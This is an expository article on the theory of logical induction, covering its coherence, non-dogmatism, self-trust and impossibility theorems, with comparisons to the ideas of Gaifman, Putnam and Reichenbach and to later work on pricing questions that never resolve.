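The individual sentences may all be independent of the axioms. For example, there may be two open questions Aₙ and Bₙ for each n. Exactly one of "Aₙ", "Bₙ but not Aₙ" and "neither" is true, whether or not the axioms settle Aₙ or Bₙ. If the three prices are 50, 40 and 25 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.15 and will owe exactly $1 in every world. If such prices came up infinitely often, the trader could make 15 cents each time.

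The theorem needs a sequence because an inductor can get any particular case wrong. A trader exploits the market only if the market keeps making the same kind of mistake, so the inductor learns the pattern across the sequence.

Affine coherence extends this to any linear relation between truth values. An affine combination is a weighted sum of sentences, possibly with a constant added, such as "1 − A − B". Let Aₙ be a sequence of such combinations in which the weights do not grow without limit and a polynomial-time program can write each one out, perhaps using the market's prices so far. Let W(Aₙ) be its value in a world W. Then

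lim inf (lowest W(Aₙ) in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ)

Here "lim inf" is roughly the highest level that a sequence eventually stays above, allowing for arbitrarily small shortfalls. A matching chain of inequalities holds for upper limits.

The left-hand inequality follows from limit coherence, because the limiting prices average over consistent worlds and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value it includes. The right-hand inequality adds that the prices on day n already respect whatever bound the limiting prices will respect.

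In the paper's example, there are seven sequences of sentences, and exactly three of the seven sentences at each position are true, but it is hard to tell which three. An inductor might give one group of seven the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 3. If it later rejected the sentence at 0.5, the other six probabilities would have to rise by about 0.5 in total. Evidence about one open question therefore changes the probabilities of others, even if nobody ever finds out which three sentences are true.

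The right-hand inequality also applies to questions with no logical relation to each other. Suppose the inductor will eventually price every question in a sequence at 70 cents or more. Then its price for the nth question on day n must approach at least 70 cents as n grows. A closely related theorem, preemptive learning, covers prices that the inductor reaches at any later time, even if it does not stay there. If, for every n, the inductor prices the nth question at p or more at some point after day n, it learns to price that question near p or higher by day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying early and selling later, even if the question were never settled.

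The inductor learns to assign now the probabilities that it would assign after more computation. Those later probabilities are eventually correct for questions that a proof settles, but for independent sentences they are only the inductor's own estimates, which no proof can confirm or refute.

### How far a price can move towards certainty

The non-dogmatism theorem says that the price of an independent sentence never converges to 0 or 1. If the price approached 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases, the trader would have spent less than $1 on shares worth $10 in any world where the sentence is true. Such worlds always remain plausible because the axioms never refute the sentence. The trader's possible winnings would grow without limit while the possible loss stayed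 below $1, which the logical induction criterion forbids. A similar strategy of selling shares rules out a price that approaches $1.

This argument is less compelling than the one about A and B, where the trader was ahead in every plausible world. Here, he might own many worthless shares, and he will never find out whether he does. The market violates the criterion only because the definition of exploitation counts possible winnings. Someone who sees no reason to worry about bets she will never have to pay could accept limit coherence and reject non-dogmatism.

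The theorem also concerns only the limit, so on any particular day an inductor may price an unproved sentence at 0 or 1, as long as the price eventually moves away from that value. The price of the sentence stating that arithmetic is consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1, although the axioms prove, for each length, that no proof of that length ends in a contradiction. This conflicts with Gaifman's demand that a reasoner become certain of a general claim as she confirms its instances.

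Non-dogmatism gives no indication of how far from 0 or 1 the price has to stay. The Occam bounds do. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer output the sentence φ. There is a positive constant C such that, if the axioms do not refute φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ))

and, if they do not prove φ,

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

A sentence that takes 20 bits to describe must keep a probability of at least about C divided by a million, and one that takes 30 bits, about C divided by a billion. The value of C depends on the inductor and on the computer used to measure length. The simpler a sentence is, the further the bounds keep its probability from both 0 and 1. A sentence and its negation have almost the same description length, since a program that writes one needs only a few extra instructions to write the other. The bounds therefore give no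 reason to prefer either of them.

Separate bounds on the probability of each sentence do not guarantee that a theory with infinitely many axioms gets a positive probability. Suppose an inductor started from pure logic alone and gave each axiom of set theory an independent 50% chance. It would give the first ten axioms together a probability of about 0.1%, and the whole theory a probability of zero. Uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that are jointly consistent with the inductor's own axioms, then some positive number is a lower bound on all their limiting prices. The sentences "the first n axioms of set theory are all true" form such a sequence if set theory is consistent, so the inductor gives the whole theory a positive probability.

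The same idea lets an inductor predict observations. Add to the language an endless supply of new basic sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which the axioms do not mention. They might record whether it rained on successive days. The inductor's limiting prices give a probability to every finite string of zeros and ones, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare these with the universal semimeasure, a version of Solomonoff's method of prediction. If someone feeds random bits to a general-purpose computer, the universal semimeasure M(σ) is roughly the probability that its output begins with the string σ. They prove that for some positive constant C and every string σ,

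P∞(σ) > C · M(σ).

This result, called domination of the universal semimeasure, means that the inductor never gives a pattern a much lower probability than Solomonoff's method does. For example, a fair coin would produce a string of a thousand zeros with probability 2^(−1000), but a short program can print zeros forever, so M gives every string of zeros at least some fixed positive probability. The inductor's limiting price for "the first n are all false" therefore also stays above a fixed positive number. Since this price never rises as n grows, the ratio of each price to the one before it approaches 1. That ratio is the probability that the next one is false given that all the earlier ones were, so after enough zeros the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to another zero.

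The reverse comparison fails, because an inductor gives positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, and the universal semimeasure gives that set probability zero. If the semimeasure gave the set positive probability, a computer could use it to generate such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore could not simply give Solomonoff's method more axioms of arithmetic each day. The probability of those axioms would shrink towards zero, and dividing by it could give erratic results.

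### Reasoning from an assumption

Mathematicians often explore what would follow if an unproved claim were true. In probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of ψ. An inductor's early prices may be too incoherent for this to work. If an inductor prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent on day 17, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define the conditional probability as 1 whenever the ratio would be 1 or more, including when ψ has price zero.

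With this definition, logical inductors are provably closed under conditioning. Conditioning all of an inductor's prices on ψ gives a logical inductor for the original axioms together with ψ. The theorem also covers infinitely many assumptions, added one per day. Conditioning an inductor for pure logic on the axioms of arithmetic, one by one, therefore gives an inductor for arithmetic.

Non-dogmatism makes logical induction useful for open questions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that non-dogmatic beliefs are easy to condition on sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, whereas dogmatic ones cause problems. A reasoner who has given a sentence ψ probability zero would have to divide by zero to condition on it. A logical inductor can assume either side of an independent question and reason well about the consequences, though this doesn't help it decide which side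 to assume. For example, it can become certain of everything that the assumption proves, and learn patterns among those consequences before their proofs arrive.

### Beliefs about one's own prices

The next group of theorems requires axioms strong enough to describe computer programs. A program computes the inductor's prices, so the language then contains sentences about them, such as "on day 500, the price of φ is above 70 cents".

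By the introspection theorem, an inductor learns what its current prices are. For any sequence of sentences φₙ that a polynomial-time program can write out, consider the claim that the price of φₙ on day n lies between two given bounds. The inductor's probability for this claim on day n is close to 1 if the price is inside the bounds by a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside them by a small margin. The margins and the errors shrink towards zero as n grows. The margins are needed because some sentences refer to their own prices, and an inductor cannot determine exactly which side of a bound such a price is on.

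Even if the sentences φₙ are all independent, running the inductor's program settles the sentences about their prices. The only settled sentences the theorem needs are therefore those about the inductor itself.

The self-trust theorems concern the logical inductor's later prices. In ordinary probability theory, a reasoner's present belief is the average of the beliefs she might have after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely she is to have each one. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 30% chance that she will find a letter that makes her 90% sure Miss Scarlet is the murderer, and that otherwise she will be 20% sure. She must now be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% sure.

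Likewise, a logical inductor comes to expect that further thinking will not, on average, change its probabilities. For the nth sentence in a suitable sequence, the gap between the probability it assigns on day n and the probability it expects to assign on a later day f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

To state this, Garrabrant and colleagues use a bundle of shares to define the expected value of a quantity such as a future price. With a precision of ten, the bundle contains a tenth of a share in each of the sentences "the later price is above 0", "above 0.1", and so on up to "above 0.9". If the later price is 0.63, seven of these sentences are true and the bundle is worth 70 cents. The precision increases every day, so the rounding error shrinks toward zero.

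A simplified trade shows why the theorem holds even if φ is never settled. Suppose an inductor's price for φ is 40 cents today, but its expected price for next year is 60 cents. A trader buys a share of φ for 40 cents. He also sells, for 60 cents, a bundle that will be worth whatever φ's price is next year. Next year he sells the share at that year's price, which is what he owes on the bundle. He keeps 20 cents whether or not φ is true. A trader who does this whenever such a gap appears, while limiting how many bundles he has outstanding, will exploit the market if the gaps never stop.

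The result that Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust is stronger. Very roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, with an error that vanishes over time.

An inductor may currently assign φ a low probability. Its probability for φ, conditional on its later assigning φ more than 95%, is still at least about 95%. In effect, the inductor treats its future confidence as well founded.

The one exception is a sentence φ that says "the inductor's later price for φ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so on that supposition the inductor ought to give φ a probability near 0, however high that price is. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually just above p.

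Self-trust here means an inductor's confidence in its own later prices. If the list eventually settles a sentence φ, the later prices converge to φ's truth value, so the confidence is justified. If φ is independent, the inductor is just as confident in its later prices, although nothing will ever confirm that they are more accurate. Two inductors could each have this confidence while their prices for φ converge to different limits.

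### Why the criterion does not fix the answers

These theorems imply that this does happen. Take a simple language that builds all its sentences from basic sentences, called atoms, using "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the axioms never mention the atoms b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which could stand for questions about which the axioms imply nothing. The deductive process lists only the axioms, one at a time.

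Any n of these atoms have 2ⁿ possible truth assignments. Choose some of the atoms and swap each of them with its negation wherever it appears. The swap rearranges the 2ⁿ assignments among themselves. Now let P be any logical inductor, and let Q be the market that prices each sentence at whatever P charges for the swapped version. Here is an invented example with two atoms, in which Q swaps b₁ and leaves b₂ alone:

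| b₁ | b₂ | Limiting price in P | Limiting price in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| False | True | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| True | False | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| True | True | 0.15 | 0.20 |

P gives b₁ a limiting probability of 40%, while Q gives it 60%.

The derivation depends on Q being a logical inductor too. If some polynomial-time trader exploited Q, a second trader could copy his orders and place them in P, using the swapped version of each sentence. He would pay the same prices, by the definition of Q. Swapping only adds "not" in front of certain atoms, so his strategy would still run in polynomial time and vary continuously with the prices. His holdings in any world would be worth as much as the first trader's in the world with only the swapped atoms' truth values reversed. The two worlds are plausible on the same days, because nothing on the list mentions those atoms. The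 two traders would therefore have the same possible gains and losses, and the second would exploit P. Since P is a logical inductor, no trader can do this, so Q is a logical inductor.

The step would fail for some other deductive processes. If the list contained "b₁ or c" some days before the axiom c, then on those days a world with b₁ and c both false would be implausible, while its counterpart with b₁ true would be plausible. Listing only the axioms avoids this. It also satisfies the definition of an inductor for a set of axioms, which requires only that the list eventually rule out exactly the worlds that conflict with them. A simple language also helps avoid the problem, because the rules for "for every" in richer languages generate theorems that mention every symbol.

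Suppose that all inductors for these axioms had the same limiting prices. Then no swap could change the limiting price of any assignment. Swaps can turn any assignment into any other, so all 2ⁿ assignments would have the same price. Exactly one of them is true, so by limit coherence each would have a price of 2⁻ⁿ. But domination of the universal semimeasure keeps the price of "the first n atoms are all false" above a fixed positive number for every n, as does uniform non-dogmatism. This is a contradiction, because 2⁻ⁿ eventually falls below any such number. If the number is 1%, for example, seven atoms are enough, since 2⁻⁷ is about 0.8%. Inductors for the same axioms can therefore have different limiting prices.

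The disagreement can be large. With 20 atoms, there are about a million assignments, so P gives at least one of them a probability of about one in a million or less. If P gives "all false" at least 1%, a suitable swap produces an inductor that gives it no more than about one in a million. The two inductors still disagree after unlimited computation, and both satisfy every theorem in this section.

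Suppose two people run the same inductor on the same 20 yes-or-no questions and differ only in how they word some of them. For example, one takes "numbers exist" as a basic question where the other takes "numbers do not exist". Both are consistent, since the probabilities each gives to a claim and its negation approach a total of 1. But the inductor favours simple patterns, and a set of answers that forms a simple pattern in one wording can be jumbled in the other. Logic gives no reason to treat one wording as more basic.

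The axioms limit these disagreements. If b₁ and b₂ are provably equivalent, each inductor's prices for the two converge to the same value. If the axioms settle a question, every inductor converges to the same answer. The more relations the axioms establish between open questions, the fewer ways inductors can disagree, but some disagreement can remain unless the axioms settle everything.

If the two sides averaged their prices, the result might not be a logical inductor. *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, a post that answers a question from Sam Eisenstat, shows this with a counterexample. Each sentence in it is true exactly when the first inductor's price for that sentence on a certain day is below 50 cents. The first inductor has to price these sentences near 50 cents. A second inductor with enough computing power to work out the first one's prices can price the true sentences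 near $1 and the false ones near zero. The average is then about 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones, so a trader who buys the sentences priced near 75 cents and sells those priced near 25 cents profits every time. These sentences are all settled, so averaging can fail even where the inductors have a common source of feedback.

A weighted average of two inductors' limiting prices is not always the limit of an inductor. SamEisenstat raised the question in *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, and someone replied that there are too few inductors for every average to be a limit. Each inductor is a computable market, so there are no more inductors than computer programs, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two different sets of limiting prices have too many weighted averages to number this way. The argument requires two different limits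 to exist, which the swap of atoms establishes. The reply left open whether an average with simple weights, such as half and half, is always the limit of some inductor.

### What each theorem requires

The table covers the theorems above and, for comparison, three that apply only to questions a proof eventually settles, which are in its first three rows. Someone thinking about a single question that nobody will ever settle can rely only on the theorems that need neither settled sentences nor a sequence of similar questions. Apart from closure under conditioning, these all concern the limit, so they don't constrain what she believes on any given day. The theorems that constrain prices on particular days all need a sequence.

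| Theorem | What it guarantees | Does it need settled sentences? | Does it need a sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability induction | High prices for theorems before their proofs arrive | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration and unbiasedness | Prices that match how often sentences turn out true | Yes | Yes |
| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | A price of 10% for an unpredictable digit | Yes | Yes |
| Preemptive learning | Early prices that anticipate later ones | No | Yes |
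| Exclusive and exhaustive alternatives | Prices of rival answers that add up to 1 | Only the relation between the answers | Yes |
| Affine coherence | Prices that respect linear relations | Only the relations | Yes |
| Introspection | Accurate beliefs about current prices | Only sentences about prices | Yes |
| Self-trust | Confidence in later prices | Only sentences about prices | Yes |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Positive probability for a whole consistent theory | No | Yes, one that a program can list |
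| Domination of the universal semimeasure | Prediction of new atoms from simple patterns | No | Yes, of new atoms |
| Convergence | A price that settles down | No | No |
| Limit coherence | Limiting prices that obey the laws of probability | Only the relations between sentences | No |
| Non-dogmatism | Limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1 for independent sentences | No | No |
| Occam bounds | A minimum distance from 0 and 1 that depends on length | No | No |
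| Closure under conditioning | An inductor for the axioms plus an assumption | No | No |

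## Impossibility results and the limits of long-run guarantees

Logical inductors do not satisfy Gaifman inductivity, which requires a reasoner to become certain of a general claim as she confirms its instances. The requirement applies to any claim of the form "for every x, P(x)" where a program can check P(x) for each number x.

Goldbach's conjecture illustrates Gaifman's condition. If the conjecture is true, a computer can confirm it for 4, 6, 8 and so on forever, and a reasoner who meets the condition will approach certainty that it is true. No computer program can meet this condition without failing badly elsewhere, even though it seems like a minimal requirement for learning from experience.

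### Why no program can meet Gaifman's demand

Sawin and Demski proved an impossibility result at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner who becomes certain of true universal claims and obeys some plausible laws of coherence must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that...". The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it claims that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes.

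Suppose a program computes a reasoner's probabilities day by day, and they converge. Gödel's technique then provides a sentence Z equivalent to the claim that, for any positive number and any day, the reasoner's probability for Z is below that number on some later day.

Suppose Z is false. Then its price has a floor. For example, suppose the price is at least 1% on every day after day 500. This is a universal claim, and anyone can check each instance by running the program. Since every instance is true, Gaifman's condition requires the reasoner to become certain of the claim. But the claim implies that Z is false, so her price for Z must approach zero, which contradicts the floor of 1%. The same argument works for any other floor and starting day.

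Z is therefore true, and its price has no positive lower bound. Since the price converges, it converges to zero, and the reasoner becomes certain that a true sentence is false. This contradicts non-dogmatism, because axioms that prove only true sentences cannot refute a true sentence.

The argument uses only two consequences of coherence: a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Giving up either would be drastic, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's requirement instead.

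*No Good Logical Conditional Probability* proves a limit on non-dogmatism. If a function takes any consistent theory and any sentence and returns the probability of the sentence given the theory, it cannot be coherent and also assign probability 1 only to sentences that the theory proves. Conditioning a logical inductor does preserve non-dogmatism, but only for assumptions that a program can list one day at a time.

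### What an inductor loses

If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms cannot prove it, the list of theorems eventually includes the conjecture's case for each even number, but the price of the conjecture itself settles below $1, say at 97 cents.

The missing 3 cents are hard to justify. If the conjecture were false, a finite search would find an even number that is a counterexample, and the list would eventually contain the refutation. So if the axioms never refute the conjecture, it must be true. The 3 cents are the probability the market gives to worlds in which "there is a counterexample" is true but "4 is a counterexample", "6 is a counterexample" and so on are all false. The axioms cannot exclude such worlds, because some mathematical structures satisfy every axiom of Peano arithmetic and also contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A trader who keeps buying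 shares at 97 cents is right about the conjecture, but his possible losses in these worlds grow without limit, so he does not count as exploiting the market.

The inductor's predictions about particular cases are not limited in the same way. Suppose a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this. The limiting price of "the program halts" then stays above zero. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the program halts within f(n) steps" approaches zero. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, the inductor comes to expect on day n that the program will still be running after 2ⁿ steps, while remaining uncertain whether it will run forever. Likewise, if its list of theorems is consistent, the inductor learns to expect the list to stay consistent for any specified period of this kind.

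How much this loss matters depends on the purpose of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a view on which the basic form of induction goes from observed cases to the next case, and the general law in between is dispensable. It credits different versions of this view to John Stuart Mill and Rudolf Carnap. On that view the loss is small, but it matters more to a mathematician who wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, because the conjecture is a general claim.

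### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Carnap hoped to find a formula for the degree to which any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable formula could do everything Carnap needed. Suppose a computable method predicts the colour of the next ball from the colours so far. Putnam's construction makes the next ball blue whenever the method gives red a probability of at least 50%, and red otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by running the method. But the method never gives the colour that comes next a probability above 50%, however long the sequence runs. The same construction works against any computable method, so every such method fails to learn some computable pattern.

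Putnam's result applies to logical inductors because they are computable. For each day n, consider a sentence that says its own price on day n is below 50 cents. These sentences form a sequence like Putnam's, and an inductor can fail to predict them and still satisfy the criterion, because no continuous trader can profit from the failure. The criterion also doesn't require an inductor to have learned, by day n, patterns that take longer than polynomial time to compute. It requires only that a limited class of traders cannot exploit the inductor, whereas Carnap's programme needed success on every computable pattern.

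Putnam also set two conditions for any system of inductive logic. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, so that the system could serve as the design for a learning machine. Gaifman credited him with noticing that these conditions conflict. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) works out how severe the conflict is when the language includes arithmetic.

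Accessibility here means how easily the probabilities can be defined. Computable functions are at the lowest level. Limit-computable functions are at the next level. For these, a program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, but without any sign of when it has done so. Higher levels require more complicated formulas. Some functions are beyond all of these levels because they are not arithmetically definable, meaning that no formula of arithmetic singles them out.

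### Assumptions that put probabilities out of reach

Mercier and colleagues begin with a system that Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982. It adds predicates for observations, such as "the nth swan is white", to the language of arithmetic. Its main assumption is that "for every x" refers only to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is natural for hypotheses about a sequence of observations, where "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on.

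Mercier and colleagues prove that this assumption implies Gaifman's condition, which is that the probability of "there is an x such that P(x)" equals the limit of the probabilities of "P(0) or P(1) or ... or P(n)" as n grows. Together with the basic laws of probability, Gaifman's condition forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

The twin prime conjecture shows how this happens. If it is true, the axioms prove, for each n, that there is a pair of twin primes above n. Every instance has probability 1, so the conjecture does too. If it is false, there are no twin primes above some n. The axioms prove this of each larger number individually, so the claim "there are no twin primes above n" has probability 1 and the conjecture has probability 0. Repeating the argument gives the same result for sentences with longer chains of "for every"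 and "there is".

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Probabilities that pick out exactly those sentences are therefore not arithmetically definable, let alone computable. Gaifman and Snir knew this and suggested that defining the probabilities of simple statements about observations was enough, because these determine all the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetical statements that were the reason for using a rich language.

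Mercier and colleagues replace truth with provability in their own system. A sentence that Peano arithmetic proves has probability 1, and if the axioms prove that two sentences are not both true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A reasoner can find probabilities that meet these conditions by going through all the sentences in order, adding each one to the axioms unless the axioms and earlier additions refute it, and adding its negation if they do. The resulting set contains every sentence or its negation, and the reasoner can give probability 1 to everything in the set. Since evidence can't change probabilities that are all 0 or 1, they take a weighted average of the probabilities from several such sets, each built from different assumptions about the observations.

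These averages are limit-computable. A program that follows the procedure can only guess at them, because it might add a sentence, later find a refutation, and have to redo every choice it made after that point. Mercier and colleagues prove that this cannot be improved much, because no program can approach all the probabilities from below or all of them from above. If one could, it could also build a complete and consistent set of answers by repeatedly choosing an answer with positive probability, which Gödel's results rule out.

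Logical induction drops some of these assumptions and weakens others:

| Assumption | Consequence | In logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| "For every" refers only to the ordinary numbers | Probabilities are not arithmetically definable | Dropped |
| Gaifman's condition | Probabilities are not arithmetically definable | Dropped |
| Theorems have probability 1, and probabilities of provably incompatible sentences add up | Probabilities are limit-computable at best | Holds for limiting prices, but not for the prices on each day |

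The limiting prices of an inductor satisfy both rules of the weaker system, so no program can compute them either. A program can compute each day's prices, but those may break the rules. Mercier and colleagues close by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic, and they suggest using "impossible worlds", which may be inconsistent. The plausible worlds in logical induction are already of this sort.

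Mercier and colleagues find limit-computable probabilities useless in practice, because a program's latest guess may be far above or below the limit. They accept that statisticians also rely on results about limits, but statisticians usually know how fast their errors shrink. For example, the margin of error in a random poll of 1,000 people is about three percentage points, and polling 4,000 people halves it.

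### No computable bound on the wait

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor's axioms can describe computer programs, no computable function f guarantees that, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, the inductor's price for φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). With such a function, one could calculate, for example, that a certain sentence, if it is a theorem, will be priced above 99 cents after day 5,000.

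If f existed, a program could decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of φ.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search finds a proof, and the second never succeeds, because f guarantees a higher price. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1. For a large enough b, the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/b, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches therefore always ends and gives the correct answer, which would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of arithmetic. No program can do this, so f cannot exist.

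The proof assumes only that a program computes the inductor's prices, that prices of theorems approach 1, and that prices of other sentences don't. Any computable method with these properties would have the same problem, not just logical inductors. The result rules out only a single formula that works for all theorems, so bounds for particular kinds of theorem may still be possible. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor computes each day and how quickly its prices converge, but they leave measuring it to future work.

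### Ruining a finite stretch of beliefs

The criterion also permits an inductor to have absurd beliefs for any finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. For example, an inductor is still an inductor if every price on the 23rd day is changed to zero.

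A logical inductor whose prices are damaged on finitely many days still cannot be exploited. Suppose a trader did exploit the damaged market. A second trader could store the damaged prices in its program and place the same orders in the original market. The two traders would pay different prices only on the damaged days, when they trade a finite number of shares, so their total gains would never differ by more than a fixed amount. Since the first trader has limited losses and unlimited possible gains, the second would too. It would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

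An attractive consequence of the theorem is that an inductor can recover from any mistake. In ordinary probability theory, by contrast, a reasoner who gives a claim probability 0 can never revise that probability by Bayes' theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that suddenly and wrongly becomes certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, and eventually corrects the error.

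But the theorem also means that no finite record of beliefs can violate the criterion. Someone who wrote down a list of probabilities every day for 80 years would produce 29,200 lists, and some logical inductor would begin with exactly those lists, whatever they contained.

### The same objection to Reichenbach

Philosophers raised a similar objection to a defence of ordinary induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents David Hume's argument against justifying induction as a dilemma. No deductive argument can justify induction, because even good inductions sometimes lead from true premises to false conclusions, and an inductive argument for induction would be circular.

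In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach argued that induction could be worth using even if nobody could show that it would succeed. Suppose someone wants to know the long-run proportion of heads for a coin. Reichenbach's rule is to estimate it by the proportion so far. The estimates will converge to the long-run proportion if there is one, and if there isn't, no method could find it. So she loses nothing by using the rule.

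But infinitely many other rules also converge. One estimates 90% for the first million tosses and only then switches to the proportion of heads so far. After 1,000 tosses with 400 heads, Reichenbach's rule gives 40% and the alternative gives 90%. Both have the same long-run guarantee, so it provides no reason to prefer 40%.

The logical induction criterion is closed under finite perturbations, which means that changing a logical inductor's probabilities on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Anyone who wants to defend a particular probability today therefore has to appeal to something besides the criterion.

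### Guarantees that arrive on time

One reply is that many theorems about inductors concern more than the eventual price of a single sentence. Consider a method that prices every sentence at $0 until it finds a proof, and at $1 afterwards. Its price for every theorem converges to $1, as Reichenbach would want, but it never prices a theorem above $0 before finding the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues use this method to show how easy it is to be right about theorems in the limit.

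By provability induction, a logical inductor eventually assigns high probabilities to theorems that a polynomial-time program can list, long before they are proved. Suppose such a program writes out a series of theorems, and the shortest proof of the nth one has 2ⁿ characters. In the standard example from "Logical Induction", the deductive process reaches the proof of the 40th theorem on day 2⁴⁰, more than a trillion days away. The inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n nonetheless approaches $1 as n grows. Provability induction also requires the prices of refutable sentences listed in the same way to approach zero, so pricing everything at $1 would not satisfy it.

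Garrabrant and colleagues call such learning "timely". It improves on Reichenbach's guarantee because an inductor can be badly wrong on day n about the nth question in the series for only finitely many n. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because there could be a billion such questions, and the one someone cares about could be among them.

The particular algorithm in the 2016 paper allows a stronger reply. Since the merged trader can gain at most $1 and lose at most $2 on its other strategies, the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars and a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ can never gain more than

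3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars.

For trader 3 with a budget of $6, the limit is $1,536. If this trader would make a guaranteed 10 cents each time the market repeated some mistake, the market can make that mistake at most 15,360 times. The criterion itself gives no definite number like this. But the limit doesn't give a date for the last mistake, and it grows very quickly with the trader's place on the list. For trader 30 with the same budget, the limit is about $206 billion.

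The choice of traders therefore matters a great deal. Someone who expects certain patterns to be useful can put the strategies that detect them at the front of the list and get much better guarantees about them. But deciding which strategies come first requires a judgement about which patterns are likely, and the criterion doesn't supply one. They could also use a smaller class of traders, but would lose all guarantees about the patterns it leaves out. Even the restriction to polynomial time only limits traders in the long run, since it allows a strategy that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n, which is already about 10³⁰ steps on day 2.

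### A criterion too strong to approximate

A practical complaint about the logical induction criterion is that it demands too much. An inductor must not be exploitable by any polynomial-time trader, including traders that bet on patterns no sensible person would look for.

The binary digits of pi illustrate the complaint. They look random, so a sensible reasoner might give each digit an even chance of being 1 until she calculates it. But a polynomial-time program can calculate the nth digit on day n. A trader could run this program and buy shares in the correct answer, so an inductor has to learn to price the nth digit correctly by day n, even without any shortcut or general insight into the digits.

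This example is less damaging than it first appears, because a reasoner with enough time to calculate a digit has no good reason to keep giving it a 50% chance. When the digits are too remote to calculate, an inductor assigns the probabilities the critic wants. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the decimal digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which are 3, 7, 61 and then a number far too large to write out. If no polynomial-time method predicts these digits, the inductor's probability that the nth of them is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows.

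The objection to the amount of computation the algorithm needs still holds. It must run more and more traders each day, and it can't safely ignore one far down the list, because even a tiny share of an unlimited gain is unlimited.

Setting the prices also takes a lot of computation. If an order involves 30 sentences with no visible logical connection, MarketMaker has to check 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of truth values for every list of prices it tries. Even if it considered only prices in whole cents, there would be about 10⁶⁰ possible lists.

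Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also has no way to direct its computation to the questions that matter for a decision. Restricting the traders to simple strategies, and listing the simplest first, might make the method easier to approximate. The theorems would then need new proofs for the smaller class of traders, and the inductor could miss any pattern that only a complicated strategy can detect.

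## Proposed rules for betting on questions that never resolve

A logical inductor can price Goldbach's conjecture at 97 cents forever, even if the conjecture is true, because no announcement ever triggers a payout to the traders who buy it. Several researchers have looked for a substitute for the missing announcement, some for mathematics and others for practical questions, such as whether a government policy worked. The substitute determines what the rules reward, which may be truth, agreement with other people, or an opinion that no longer changes.

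### Provability and truth

The obvious way to bet on a mathematical sentence is to buy a share that pays $1 when someone proves it. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out that the price of such a share measures the chance of a proof, not the chance that the sentence is true. For example, "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is independent of the Peano axioms, so neither a share in it nor a share in its negation ever pays. Both prices fall to zero, although one of the two sentences must be true.

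Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares in plausible worlds, so the two prices approach a total of $1. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh still find it unsatisfactory because plausible worlds ignore the meanings of "there is" and "for every", which is why the price of Goldbach's conjecture can stay 3 cents short of $1. They also object that logical induction takes its axioms as given. They would prefer a market that explains why people trust the axioms, ideally by showing that traders who rely on them make money.

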